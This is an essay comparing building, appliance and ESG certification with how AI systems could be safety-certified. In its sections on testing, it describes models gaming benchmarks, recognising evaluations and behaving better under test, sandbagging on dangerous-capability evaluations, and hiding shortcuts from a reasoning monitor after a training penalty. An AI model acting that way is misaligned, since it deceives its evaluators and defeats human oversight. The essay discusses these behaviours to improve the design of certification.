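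Clay and colleagues think budgets explain this. A team that spends more on efficient taps and irrigation has less left for insulation and heating, and LEED awards points for both. This is compensation in real buildings, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Some water-saving equipment, such as sensors, itself uses electricity. When Clay and colleagues used only data from 2000 onwards, the link between water scores and energy use was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Teams also chose which points to pursue, so buildings with high water scores may have differed in other ways.

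In the 2021 version of their study, Clay and colleagues blamed the lack of energy savings entirely on trade-offs between criteria. The revised version, published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2023, adds two other likely causes. Federal buildings without certificates were also becoming more efficient, which left less for LEED to add. Energy use in the LEED buildings also appeared to rise after the year in which teams usually collected data for certification, although the rise was not statistically significant. Points on other criteria probably replaced some energy savings, but we can't tell from the study how much.

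Brolinson, Palmer and Walls, whom Clay and colleagues cite, found that Energy Star certification of commercial buildings brought no energy savings either, because the buildings that earned it were already efficient. A single-criterion certificate can identify good buildings without improving any, so it does not follow that GSA should have used Energy Star.

### Buying the cheapest points

A team that needs a certain total can list the credits it has not yet earned, divide the cost of each by its points and start with the cheapest per point. It stops when it reaches that total, which leaves the properties that cost most to improve unchanged.

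Consultants for GSA's cost study priced the credits in LEED version 2.1 for a model courthouse and a model office building. They found no correlation between a credit's points and its cost, so a team can save money by choosing the cheaper credits.

| Measure | Extra cost in GSA's models | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Low-emission carpets | None or low (under $50,000) | 1 |
| Certified wood in the office building | About $77,000 | 1 |
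| Certified wood in the courthouse | Almost $600,000 | 1 |
| Planted roof on the courthouse | About $580,000 | 2 |
| Renewable energy | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars | 1 |

One of the two points for the planted roof was for managing stormwater. The courthouse could earn the same point with more plants and less paving, which reduced the construction cost.

A Gold courthouse would have had the same plaque with either of two sets of credits. The cheaper set added 1.4% to the cost of building an ordinary courthouse, or about $0.8 million, and the more expensive set added 8.1%, or about $4.7 million. The cheapest way of reaching the basic Certified level saved money, before fees for design and paperwork.

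GSA's consultants recommend, roughly, that a team first count the credits it already earns by meeting federal building standards, then take those that its site and materials make free or nearly free. The team should consider the expensive credits last, weighing their cost against long-term benefits such as lower running costs. This is sensible advice for spending public money, but the first step earns points for things the government would have done anyway.

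USA Today's reporters reviewed 7,100 certified commercial buildings and found that designers targeted the easiest and cheapest points. The blog post *The Top 10 Least Popular Green Building Strategies in LEED* (2012) reproduces their list of the least-earned credits, which includes on-site renewable energy and a 42% improvement in energy performance. Cost isn't the only explanation for the list. It also includes reusing 95% of a building's exterior, which a team can't do on an empty site.

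The bike rack is critics' favourite example of a cheap point, but a less convincing one. Scientific American's *LEED Compliance Not Required for Designing Green Buildings* reports the complaint that a building can earn a point for installing one. GSA's version of the credit also involved showers and changing rooms, and GSA's *Individual LEED Credit Reviews* put it in the highest cost category for the courthouse, at 0.43% of the construction cost.

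A rating should reward a cheap, useful measure that most builders neglect. LEEDuser's *USA Today Story on LEED Misses the Mark*, a reply to the newspaper, admits that some projects earned points for measures they had to take anyway or took only for the points, but argues that LEED is meant to bring environmental and social benefits, not to make owners spend money.

When points reflect neither the cost of a measure nor its benefit, teams will neglect some measures that are well worth their cost because other points are cheaper. A low cost per point is not a fault in itself.

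### What a developer would buy

Costs could vary much more widely under AI ratings. Suppose a chatbot has 44 points out of 100, and its developer wants a Silver certificate, which requires 60.

| Improvement | Points | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | 6 | $50,000 | $8,333 |
| Write a procedure for reporting incidents | 5 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Document how the company handles personal data | 5 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
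| Halve the rate of harmful answers to ordinary questions | 8 | $2 million | $250,000 |
| Resist determined attempts to get help with weapons | 10 | $20 million | $2 million |

The developer buys the first three improvements for $300,000 and reaches exactly 60 points without making any of the chatbot's answers safer. Like System A in the earlier example, the chatbot gets good marks for privacy and transparency and a poor one for weapons misuse.

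The certifier could double the points for resisting weapons misuse, but each point would still cost the developer $1 million. The improvement would have to be worth 667 points on a 100-point scale to cost as little per point as the data-handling documents, and no reasonable set of weights can make up that difference. If the certifier required a minimum score for resisting weapons misuse, the developer would have to do the expensive work or go without the certificate.

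A good written procedure for reporting incidents may reveal a fault that no test found, just as a cheap LEED credit may bring a real benefit. But an assessor can confirm in an afternoon that the procedure exists, while finding out whether staff follow it takes much longer. Resistance to rare, severe misuse, by contrast, takes continuing work against people who keep inventing new methods, and success is visible only as the absence of disasters.

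The example also assumes that the developer cares only about the certificate. Many large developers already work on weapons misuse for other reasons, including fear of liability and of the harm itself. A points rating is more likely to misdirect companies that would not otherwise do this work.

### Six ratings of the same company

Investors already use multi-criteria ratings that rely heavily on what companies disclose. These ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as pollution, working conditions and how the board operates. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014.

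Correlations between pairs of ESG agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation for credit ratings is about 0.99. Credit agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will default, but ESG agencies have no agreed outcome to predict, so Berg (2025) expects them to keep disagreeing.

To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They then split the disagreement into three parts.

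| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Both consider lobbying, but it counts for more with one | 6% |

Most of the disagreement would have remained even if every agency had used the same weights, which is surprising given how much of the argument about points ratings concerns weights. Weights can still decide a close ranking, as in the AI Safety Index. But two AI raters could both give weapons misuse 40% of the total and still reach opposite results if one reads the developer's policy on weapons and the other has experts try to get weapons instructions out of the chatbot.

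Berg and colleagues' estimates also show that policies can count for more than results. Moody's ESG gave a company's environmental policy almost six times the weight of its greenhouse gas emissions. Three agencies recorded environmental fines, but the estimated weight of fines was zero in all three ratings. An AI rating would have the same fault if it gave points for a safety framework but deducted none for incidents.

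When the same agency scored a company in several categories, a company that did well in one tended to do well in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI certifier could reduce it by assigning different assessors to different hazards and not showing them the other results.

Disagreement between raters becomes more dangerous if applicants can choose their rater. Investors pay for ESG ratings, so companies have little chance to shop for a generous agency. AI developers may have more chance to do so, since Connecticut's pilot allows up to five verifiers. Suppose five raters score companies on a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.54 between each pair. A company of average quality that publishes only its best result would on average score about 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than roughly 78% of companies would score on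 any single rating.

A single official rating would prevent this, but it would also give companies one measure to manipulate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings for that reason, and because they think a standard would fix an imperfect measure in place. A regulator could instead let several organisations rate AI systems by their own methods and require developers to publish every rating they receive.

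### Do weights, prerequisites and category scores solve the problem?

Defenders of points ratings can reply that a scheme's designers can correct most of these faults. Designers can publish the weights, give more points to what matters, set prerequisites for every applicant, and publish each category's score alongside the total. LEEDuser says that each new version of LEED has closed some loopholes.

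Some evidence suggests that better weights help, since teams seem to pursue energy points when enough are available. In version 2.2 of LEED, every credit was worth one point. The 2009 version gave credits different weights and assigned 35 of its 110 points to energy. Pushkar and Verbitsky compared 913 Silver and 685 Gold buildings under that version in eight US states. The two levels differed most in energy points, and in six of the states teams relied mainly on energy to move from Silver to Gold.

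However, those points generally rewarded designers' predictions of energy performance rather than later meter readings. More than half of the federal buildings that Clay and colleagues studied had certificates from a version of LEED with the same 35 energy points, yet the average saving was still unclear. Changing the weights hasn't stopped applicants from aiming just for the thresholds either, since scores in Overbey's sample still clustered near the minimums.

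The argument for prerequisites is stronger, because applicants can't make up for missing one by earning cheaper points elsewhere. In 2016, the council's members voted to raise the minimum simulated energy improvement from 10% to 18% for new buildings and from 5% to 14% for major renovations. A team that would otherwise have earned its points elsewhere now had to improve the energy design. But none of these studies measures what the stricter minimums achieved, and the figures are again simulated. Stricter minimums also leave the trade-offs above the minimum in place, as Clay and colleagues point out.

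The best evidence favours category scores. In the federal buildings, GSA could learn little about energy savings from a building's certificate but a good deal from its energy score. But publishing scores is not enough to change what applicants do. LEED's exact totals were already public when teams' scores clustered at the thresholds, presumably because buyers, tenants and lawmakers paid more attention to the levels. GSA could have required a minimum energy score in its contracts instead of an overall level, and a hospital buying a chatbot could require a minimum privacy score.

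A category score is also only as informative as the measurements behind it. Clay and colleagues had water data for about half of their sample, and in those buildings higher water scores were not statistically significantly associated with lower water use. A published score for weapons misuse could be just as uninformative if developers earned it mostly by adopting policies.

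## Can the test be trusted when applicants adapt to it?

A developer that adopts a policy to earn points at least has the policy. But in 2010, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, showed that a company could get the Energy Star label without having a product.

### Fifteen products that did not exist

For *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO investigators invented four manufacturing firms and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones to make them look real. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody from the programme phoned or visited them. The investigators then used the firms to apply for labels for 20 invented products.

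The programme gave the label to 15 products, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. The 15 included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a room air cleaner whose photograph on the firm's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. Real companies found two of the invented firms on the list of partners and asked to buy from them.

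The deception worked because the programme mostly took manufacturers' figures on trust. An automated system handled some applications, and staff looked at them only if the figures were unusual. The alarm clock's figures were plausible, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read its description. The investigators also made an implausible claim, that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the list, and the programme accepted an email confirming the number.

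Only four of the 20 products needed an outside check. The programme rejected a ventilating fan after the testing institute told officials it had never tested it. It also rejected a light bulb that had no results from an accredited laboratory. For the air cleaner, the form asked for a laboratory's safety file number. The investigators left the space blank and said by email that the product met the standard, and the programme accepted this. It did not respond to the application for the fourth product, a string of lights. Requiring an independent test therefore helped only when someone contacted the laboratory.

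GAO's experiment shows what a dishonest firm could have done, but not how many firms did it. The investigators tested only the application process. Officials replied that they also tested some products already on sale and that manufacturers reported one another. Competitors' complaints had led to the dispute over how LG tested its refrigerators. But these checks come after people have bought the product.

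### Testing products from the shelf

The agencies reacted within weeks. By 10 April 2010, they had ended self-certification and automatic approval, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (2010). Staff now had to review every product, and manufacturers had to submit reports from independent laboratories. Outside certification became compulsory the following year. Manufacturers could still use their own unaccredited laboratories, but only for tests that an outsider witnessed or supervised, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains. Under the new system, certification bodies also had to retest at least 10% of certified basic models, according to the government's *ENERGY STAR® Testing and Verification*.

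EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports that these bodies retested more than 1,200 products in 2023 and that EPA disqualified 74, about 6%. This percentage is not an estimate of the failure rate among all products on sale, because EPA can nominate up to half of the products tested. If it had nominated 600 and 10% of those had failed, a failure rate of about 2% among the other 600 would have produced the same total.

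The figures also can't show whether the reforms reduced cheating. Around the time of the GAO report, Architect Magazine mentioned an audit in which 98% of labelled products met the requirements, which would mean that most manufacturers were honest even when the programme hardly checked. But the audit and the 2023 tests covered different products. The evidence that close supervision works is somewhat better for light bulbs, which have failed more often than other products. EPA reports that the disqualification rate for compact fluorescent bulbs fell after it tightened oversight of their makers.

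Even a good retest needs a margin for error. For refrigerators and other products that manufacturers certify by testing several units, the certification body obtains four units and tests the last three only if the first misses the requirement by 5% or more (EPA, 2024). The top-freezer refrigerator in the earlier example has a limit of 356 kilowatt-hours. If the first unit used 370, testing would stop, although the refrigerator would be only about 6% below the legal maximum instead of the 10% that the label requires. The margin protects manufacturers from losing the label over one slightly poor unit, but it also leaves some slack for those that design their products to just meet the threshold.

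### Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory

Independent laboratories cannot protect buyers if a product works differently during the test than in normal use. GAO mentioned findings that appliance makers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Volkswagen used software to manipulate emissions tests of diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 that it sold in the United States.

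US regulators measured a car's exhaust for nitrogen oxides, pollutants that irritate the lungs and help form smog, while the car ran through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile. According to EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount.

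The evidence came from outside the certification system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary drives, using portable equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. A BMW generally stayed within the limit, except on a hilly route, so neither the equipment nor road driving in general could explain Volkswagen's results.

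Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its 2016 models. That was in September 2015, more than a year after road tests had exposed the problem.

The laboratory test was accurate about what it measured, and more tests of the same kind would have given the same reassuring result. A second test helped because it was run under conditions that the software did not treat as a test.

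### Training for the exam

AI developers can do well on a known test without special software, by training a model on the questions or similar ones, or by adjusting it until the score goes up. The model may then be no safer when people ask it other questions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether models do what their developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

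A developer can also benefit from luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many results inflates the score even if nobody trains on the test. In the earlier calculation, a chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 prompts without one. If a developer could enter 27 equally unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passed would be

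1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

A certifier therefore has to count every attempt, including those that the developer would prefer to forget.

Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which was which. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now well over a year old, and in Kaplan's comparison of four recent Claude models, the most capable was the most likely to recognise an audit.

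Recognising test questions makes a model's score misleading only if the model also answers them differently. Suppose a chatbot normally gives a harmful answer once in 500 times, twice the permitted rate. Its chance of passing the test of 2,995 prompts would be 0.25%. If it recognised 80% of the prompts as test questions and always answered those safely, it would give a harmful answer to only one test prompt in 2,500, and its chance of passing would rise to about 30%. A longer test would estimate the one-in-2,500 rate more precisely but would not remove the bias.

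A model being tested for dangerous abilities might perform worse than it could, which could keep it below the threshold that triggers extra safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Fines and lawsuits deter deliberate cheating but do less to prevent a fault the developer doesn't know about.

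### A penalty that changed the wording

A monitor can read a model's written reasoning for signs of a shortcut, such as satisfying the program that grades a piece of code without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. This made the reasoning a less reliable warning sign. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report.

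| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is the fall in suspicious words, not in shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a big improvement while the behaviour got worse.

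This was a small experimental run and not part of any model that Google released. But the penalty probably caused the change, because in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. A certifier that relies on written reasoning should ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model during training for how that reasoning looks. If so, clean reasoning is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

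### What a safety score can leave out

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines six benchmarks that test whether models that handle both pictures and text notice when a request is dangerous in a particular setting. For example, advice on keeping a bonfire going is fine if the picture shows a fire pit but dangerous if it shows a fire next to trees.

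One part of a benchmark called MSSBench has 1,200 such cases. Barrios and Barrios labelled them by image size alone, marking a case unsafe if the picture's longer side was more than 640 pixels. This rule was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly better, at 88.4%. Two did about as well as the rule, and four did worse.

The rule works because the people who built the benchmark took the safe pictures from a standard collection and the unsafe ones from the web, which happened to be larger. There is no sign that the commercial models exploited this, since none of them did clearly worse on the 212 cases where the size rule gives the wrong answer. But if a developer trained a model on this benchmark, the model could learn to rely on picture size, and its score would not reveal this. Barrios and Barrios put together a smaller set of 88 pairs with matching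 sizes, on which the rule does no better than chance.

Another benchmark, HoliSafe, had a different weakness. One model could tell dangerous cases from safe ones quite well from the written request, without the picture. Its score may still be some evidence of safety, but it doesn't show whether the model understands the pictures.

The audit also compared a model's internal score, the resulting label and the answer a user would get. In one example, the user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The question was paired with either a picture of a rail yard from above or one showing the view of a person standing on the track. The small model Qwen3.5-2B gave the rail yard an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the track 26.9%. It correctly ranked the track as riskier, but labelled both scenes safe because the threshold was 50%. Another small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, gave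 the track 70.4% and labelled it correctly. When the researchers asked only for camera settings, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track.

The example is fairly typical. Qwen3.5-2B gave the more dangerous scene the higher score in 88% of 600 pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. The best possible threshold would have raised its accuracy on single scenes from 69.8% to 79.0%. The rest of the gap has other causes. For example, dangerous scenes in one situation can score lower than safe ones in another, which no single threshold can fix.

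The answers were worse still. In 150 pairs, Qwen3.5-2B warned of some risk in 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B warned in about a quarter of each. These are small models that people can run on their own computers, and larger ones may do better. The scores and answers also came from different instructions, since the researchers asked about safety only when collecting the scores. But certifiers need to think about this difference, because users rarely remind a chatbot to consider safety. A certificate should depend on the answers people get, even though a probability is much easier to compare with a threshold.

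### One test or many

A certifier with a single test can put more effort into examining it for leaks like the picture sizes, checking how the graders mark and investigating suspicious results. But every applicant can also aim at that one test. With many tests, no single trick is enough, but each test gets less attention. MSSBench and the other five benchmarks were already in use before Barrios and Barrios checked them for shortcuts, and a rating based on all six would have included their faults.

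Using many tests protects against gaming only to the extent that an applicant has to game many of them. Suppose a certifier that concentrates on one test has a 90% chance of noticing if an applicant has gamed it, while the same staff spread over ten tests have only a 30% chance on each. If the chances are independent, the staff running ten tests have a 30% chance of catching an applicant who games one of them, an 88% chance if the applicant games six, and a 92% chance if the applicant games seven. Ten tests therefore give better protection than one only when an applicant has to game at least seven.

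| Design | Tests the applicant must game | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 10% |
| Ten tests | 1 | 70% |
| Ten tests | 3 | 34% |
| Ten tests | 10 | 3% |

Under a weighted total, an applicant that is a few points short can choose which test to game, and will probably pick the one with the weakest checks. If every hazard has a floor, the applicant must deal with every hazard where it falls short, so a generally unsafe system would probably get caught. But a system with one serious weakness would have to game only one test, and could do so more easily than if the certifier had no other tests to check. This is another reason to have few floors and check them closely.

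The calculation also assumes that each trick works on only one test. This assumption is reasonable if a developer trains on known questions, since training on privacy questions won't help much with questions about weapons. It fails if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better in every test. Ten tests in the same style could then all be wrong, just as ten laboratories would all have approved the same Volkswagen.

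If a multi-criteria rating relies on company records, an assessor who doesn't check them can be misled much as the officials who accepted an email about the dehumidifier were. Applicants can more easily tune a product to pass a single behavioural test, but the certifier can run that test on the actual product.

### Secret questions and surprise tests

A public test procedure makes results repeatable, which is one of Energy Star's strengths, but it also lets manufacturers see exactly what to design for. An AI certifier could show developers what its test covers by publishing the method and some sample questions, while keeping the scored questions secret, as MLCommons does with its 12,000 official prompts.

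The certifier could also compare results on public and secret prompts of the same kind. If a chatbot gave 15 harmful answers to 3,000 public prompts and 45 to 3,000 secret ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Unless the secret prompts were harder, the most likely explanation would be that the applicant had tuned the chatbot to the public ones.

Secret questions do not stay secret indefinitely, because the developer can record them when a tester puts them to a model running on the developer's computers. The certifier would need a contract that forbids training on the questions, and preferably new questions each time. A model may still recognise the test, because new questions can still look like test questions. Examining a sample of real conversations, with names and other personal details removed, is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road.

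A certifier could retest a chatbot after release by opening ordinary customer accounts and testing whatever version the public gets, without telling the developer. This could catch changes that the developer had not reported or did not consider important, which the reassessment procedures in Connecticut's pilot might miss.

Evaluators can learn little through customer accounts about how the developer trained the model, what it found in its own tests, or what its unreleased models can do. To learn these things, they need access inside the company.

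### What METR saw and what it could publish

The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with different amounts of access. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. An evaluator can find such faults just by reading the company's argument.

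Reviewers who rely only on a company's own report can't find facts that the company left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the report that Anthropic gave them for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

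In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests of models go wrong, and should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

METR had wider access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research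 accounted for most of the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but the access led it to think that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of Anthropic's public report would have had much less evidence for that judgement.

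Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have a similar problem. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic thought it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to say that there were redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

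These terms are better than a veto because the public can tell that the published case is incomplete, and Anthropic could not simply delete an unwelcome conclusion. But outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and METR itself says that much of that evidence could support more than one interpretation.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The secrecy has a plausible purpose, since helping competitors to speed up could be dangerous. But it also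 protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material each reason would justify hiding.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having on these terms, and suggests that the US Congress demand the full version. Less publicly, a second evaluator could examine the same evidence and publish whether it agrees.

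Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a more basic obstacle is that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Wider access won't solve these problems, since even an evaluator who has read every company document still needs a claim specific enough to test, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers in a stated kind of use.

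## How thresholds change over time, and who changes them

Buyers learn less from a certificate as more products earn it, however precise its requirement is. A shopper who looks for an efficiency label avoids the worst three-quarters of televisions if a quarter of them carry it, but only the worst tenth if 90% do. Televisions with the Energy Star label had more than 90% of the market for some time before EPA changed the requirement, according to the agency's *ENERGY STAR Products Program Strategic Vision and Guiding Principles* (2012).

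### What makes Energy Star change a requirement

EPA usually sets a requirement that about the top quarter of models will meet when it takes effect. As those models sell, their market share rises towards the 35% or 50% that prompts a review. EPA also reviews fast-changing products, such as displays, every two years and slower ones at least every three. A stricter legal minimum or a faulty test procedure can prompt a revision too. By May 2012, EPA had made more than 150 revisions in over 60 product categories.

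EPA does not automatically revise a threshold when labelled products reach a high market share. Before revising the one for televisions, it needed a fair way to measure how much electricity different screen technologies use while switched on. The agency also argues that a popular label has not failed, since every labelled product still saves energy. If products can't be made much more efficient at a reasonable cost, it may retire their label, as it did for most lighting at the end of 2024.

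Under EPA's *Revising or Establishing an ENERGY STAR Product Specification* (2018), the agency publishes one to four drafts and then a final draft. The public has at least 30 days to comment on each draft and two weeks on the final one, so the comment periods alone take six weeks to more than four months. The U.S. Code (2011) also requires "reasonable notice" of a new requirement and sets a default lead time of 270 days before it takes effect. For furnaces, the final version was ready by December 2025 and due to take effect on 31 July 2026 (ENERGY STAR, 2025).

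### Why A+++ became C

The EU's graded label had the same problem. By the end of February 2021, over 90% of products were graded A+, A++ or A+++, according to Europe Direct, an EU information service. Almost no products were graded below D, and the European Commission (2021) called the label partly a "victim of its own success". The top grade also varied between products, from A to A+++, so a shopper who saw an A could not tell whether anything better existed.

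The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) therefore restored a plain scale from A to G. The new labels reached shops in March 2021 for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and in September for lamps. The European Commission (2021) explained that a product rated A+++ could become a C without using any more electricity.

The regulation also requires the Commission to review a label when it expects the technology to improve further and estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B. It then has up to three years to finish its study. A new scale should start with class A empty, and at least ten years should pass before most models reach it. If the technology is likely to develop faster than usual, both A and B should start empty.

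These forecasts have proved difficult even for household appliances. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) found that 90% of registered washing machine models were in class A within six years of the review. Electronic displays improved more slowly than expected, and a quarter of models were still in class G.

The process is also slow. The labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and by June 2026 the EU had revised only six of its 15 labels. The rules for starting a review depend on sales, but the Commission's product database records models, not sales.

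### AI tests become too easy within months

Epoch AI tests AI systems with a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched the most difficult part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the best systems now score too close to 100% for the test to distinguish between them.

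Suppose a regulator had set a score of 50% on Tier 4 as the trigger for a safety review in July 2025, and had planned to revise the trigger after two years, Energy Star's interval for fast-changing products. The best model would have had a nearly perfect score ten months before the revision was due. If the regulator had instead begun a European-style review in July 2025, the new trigger would have arrived in 2029 or 2030.

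A regulator could start work on a harder test as soon as the best system scored, say, 30% on the current one, much as the EU does when class A begins to fill. It could also use a capability index, which can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale.

### When every chatbot passes

If every leading model solves a set of mathematics problems, the test no longer helps anyone compare them, but a limit on harmful answers is still useful when every model meets it. If all chatbots give fewer than 1 harmful answer in 1,000, the certificate doesn't help buyers choose, but buyers are safer than before. The certifier could then retire the certificate if a law kept the limit in place. EPA likewise counts a legal standard at the Energy Star level as a reason to retire a label.

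But the same limit can allow more harm as AI systems become more capable and more people use them. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and each harmful answer does $1 of damage on average, for a total of $10,000 a day. Its successor gives 50 million answers a day, and each harmful one does twice as much damage because people trust the chatbot with more serious tasks. At the same rate of harmful answers, the damage is now $100,000 a day. To bring it back to $10,000, the certifier would have to tighten the limit to 1 in 10,000. A chatbot would then have to answer about 30,000 prompts without a harmful answer, instead of 2,995.

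Some limits hardly matter until a model reaches a certain level of ability. If a model is too poor at chemistry to help anyone make a weapon, it matters little whether it refuses requests to do so, but a more capable successor needs a strict limit on the same requests. A certifier could use a capability test to decide when stricter safety requirements apply. Saturation is less of a problem here, since every model near the top of the test should face the stricter requirements. Under OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, limits on capability would rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

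A threshold can also follow the market. If a certifier tested all the main chatbots every six months and certified the safest quarter, it would not have to predict progress. That might work for everyday faults, but it would be dangerous for serious hazards, because a quarter of the chatbots would still qualify even if all of them became worse at resisting requests for help with weapons.

### Changing one number or a whole rating

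A certifier with a single threshold can tighten it by changing one number, but applicants can easily see how the change would affect them. If EPA proposed raising the required saving for refrigerators from 10% to 15%, each manufacturer could count how many of its models would lose the label and decide how hard to lobby.

When EPA re-examined its procedures in 2017 and 2018, manufacturers and their trade associations submitted 11 of the 18 responses listed on its *ENERGY STAR Product Guidelines and Procedures Feedback*. Others came from environmental groups and a utility. Groups that promote efficiency also try to influence the requirements. The Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025), conducted by consultants, examines whether the alliance affected how strict the requirement for windows became. A list of participants does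 not show who influenced the outcome, but EPA does publish the comments and its replies. An AI certifier would need similar openness, because the companies with the most to lose from a stricter limit would also know the most about the models.

A certifier revising a multi-criteria rating may have to change the criteria, the weights and the cut-offs, and each change affects the others. LEED version 5 kept the old cut-offs, but one college building that had earned four points for its water use could now earn up to eight. A Gold certificate under version 4 therefore means something different from one under version 5. Lobbying is also harder to follow, because a company that can't get a criterion removed may persuade the certifier to reduce the criterion's weight or to offer more points for something the company already does.

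Results from a scheme with one criterion can also become hard to compare if the test changes. The European Commission says that old and new energy labels are "rarely comparable", partly because testing and calculation methods often changed along with the scale. If Energy Star tightens a requirement but keeps the test, anyone can compare an old refrigerator's electricity use with the new limit. An AI certifier that needs a new test could run both versions on the same models for a few months and publish both sets of results.

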